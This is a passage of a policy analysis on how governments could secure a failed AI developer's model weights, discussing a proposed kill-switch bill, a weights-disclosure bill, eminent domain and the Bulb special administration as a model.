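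Two members of the House proposed narrower powers in July 2026 with the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown over catastrophic harm. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports penalties of up to $20 million a day and a revenue threshold of $500 million, which a developer in decline could fall below. Switching off a service also does not secure the weights.

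An earlier bill would require developers to give the government their weights on request for safety evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government might therefore already have a copy if a developer failed, but it would not control the developer's own copies.

The government could instead take the weights through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. The Constitution requires just compensation, so creditors would receive the value of what they lost. Taking the weights would cost little for an old model that nobody wanted and a great deal for a leading one.

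Britain uses another approach for failed energy suppliers. When Bulb failed in November 2021, a court appointed special administrators whose legal duty was to keep customers supplied until another company could take over. The government lent money to keep Bulb running, and Octopus Energy took on its customers about a year later. A similar law for AI could require the administrator to protect the weights as well as the service, and the court would have to respect that duty even if creditors preferred a quicker sale.
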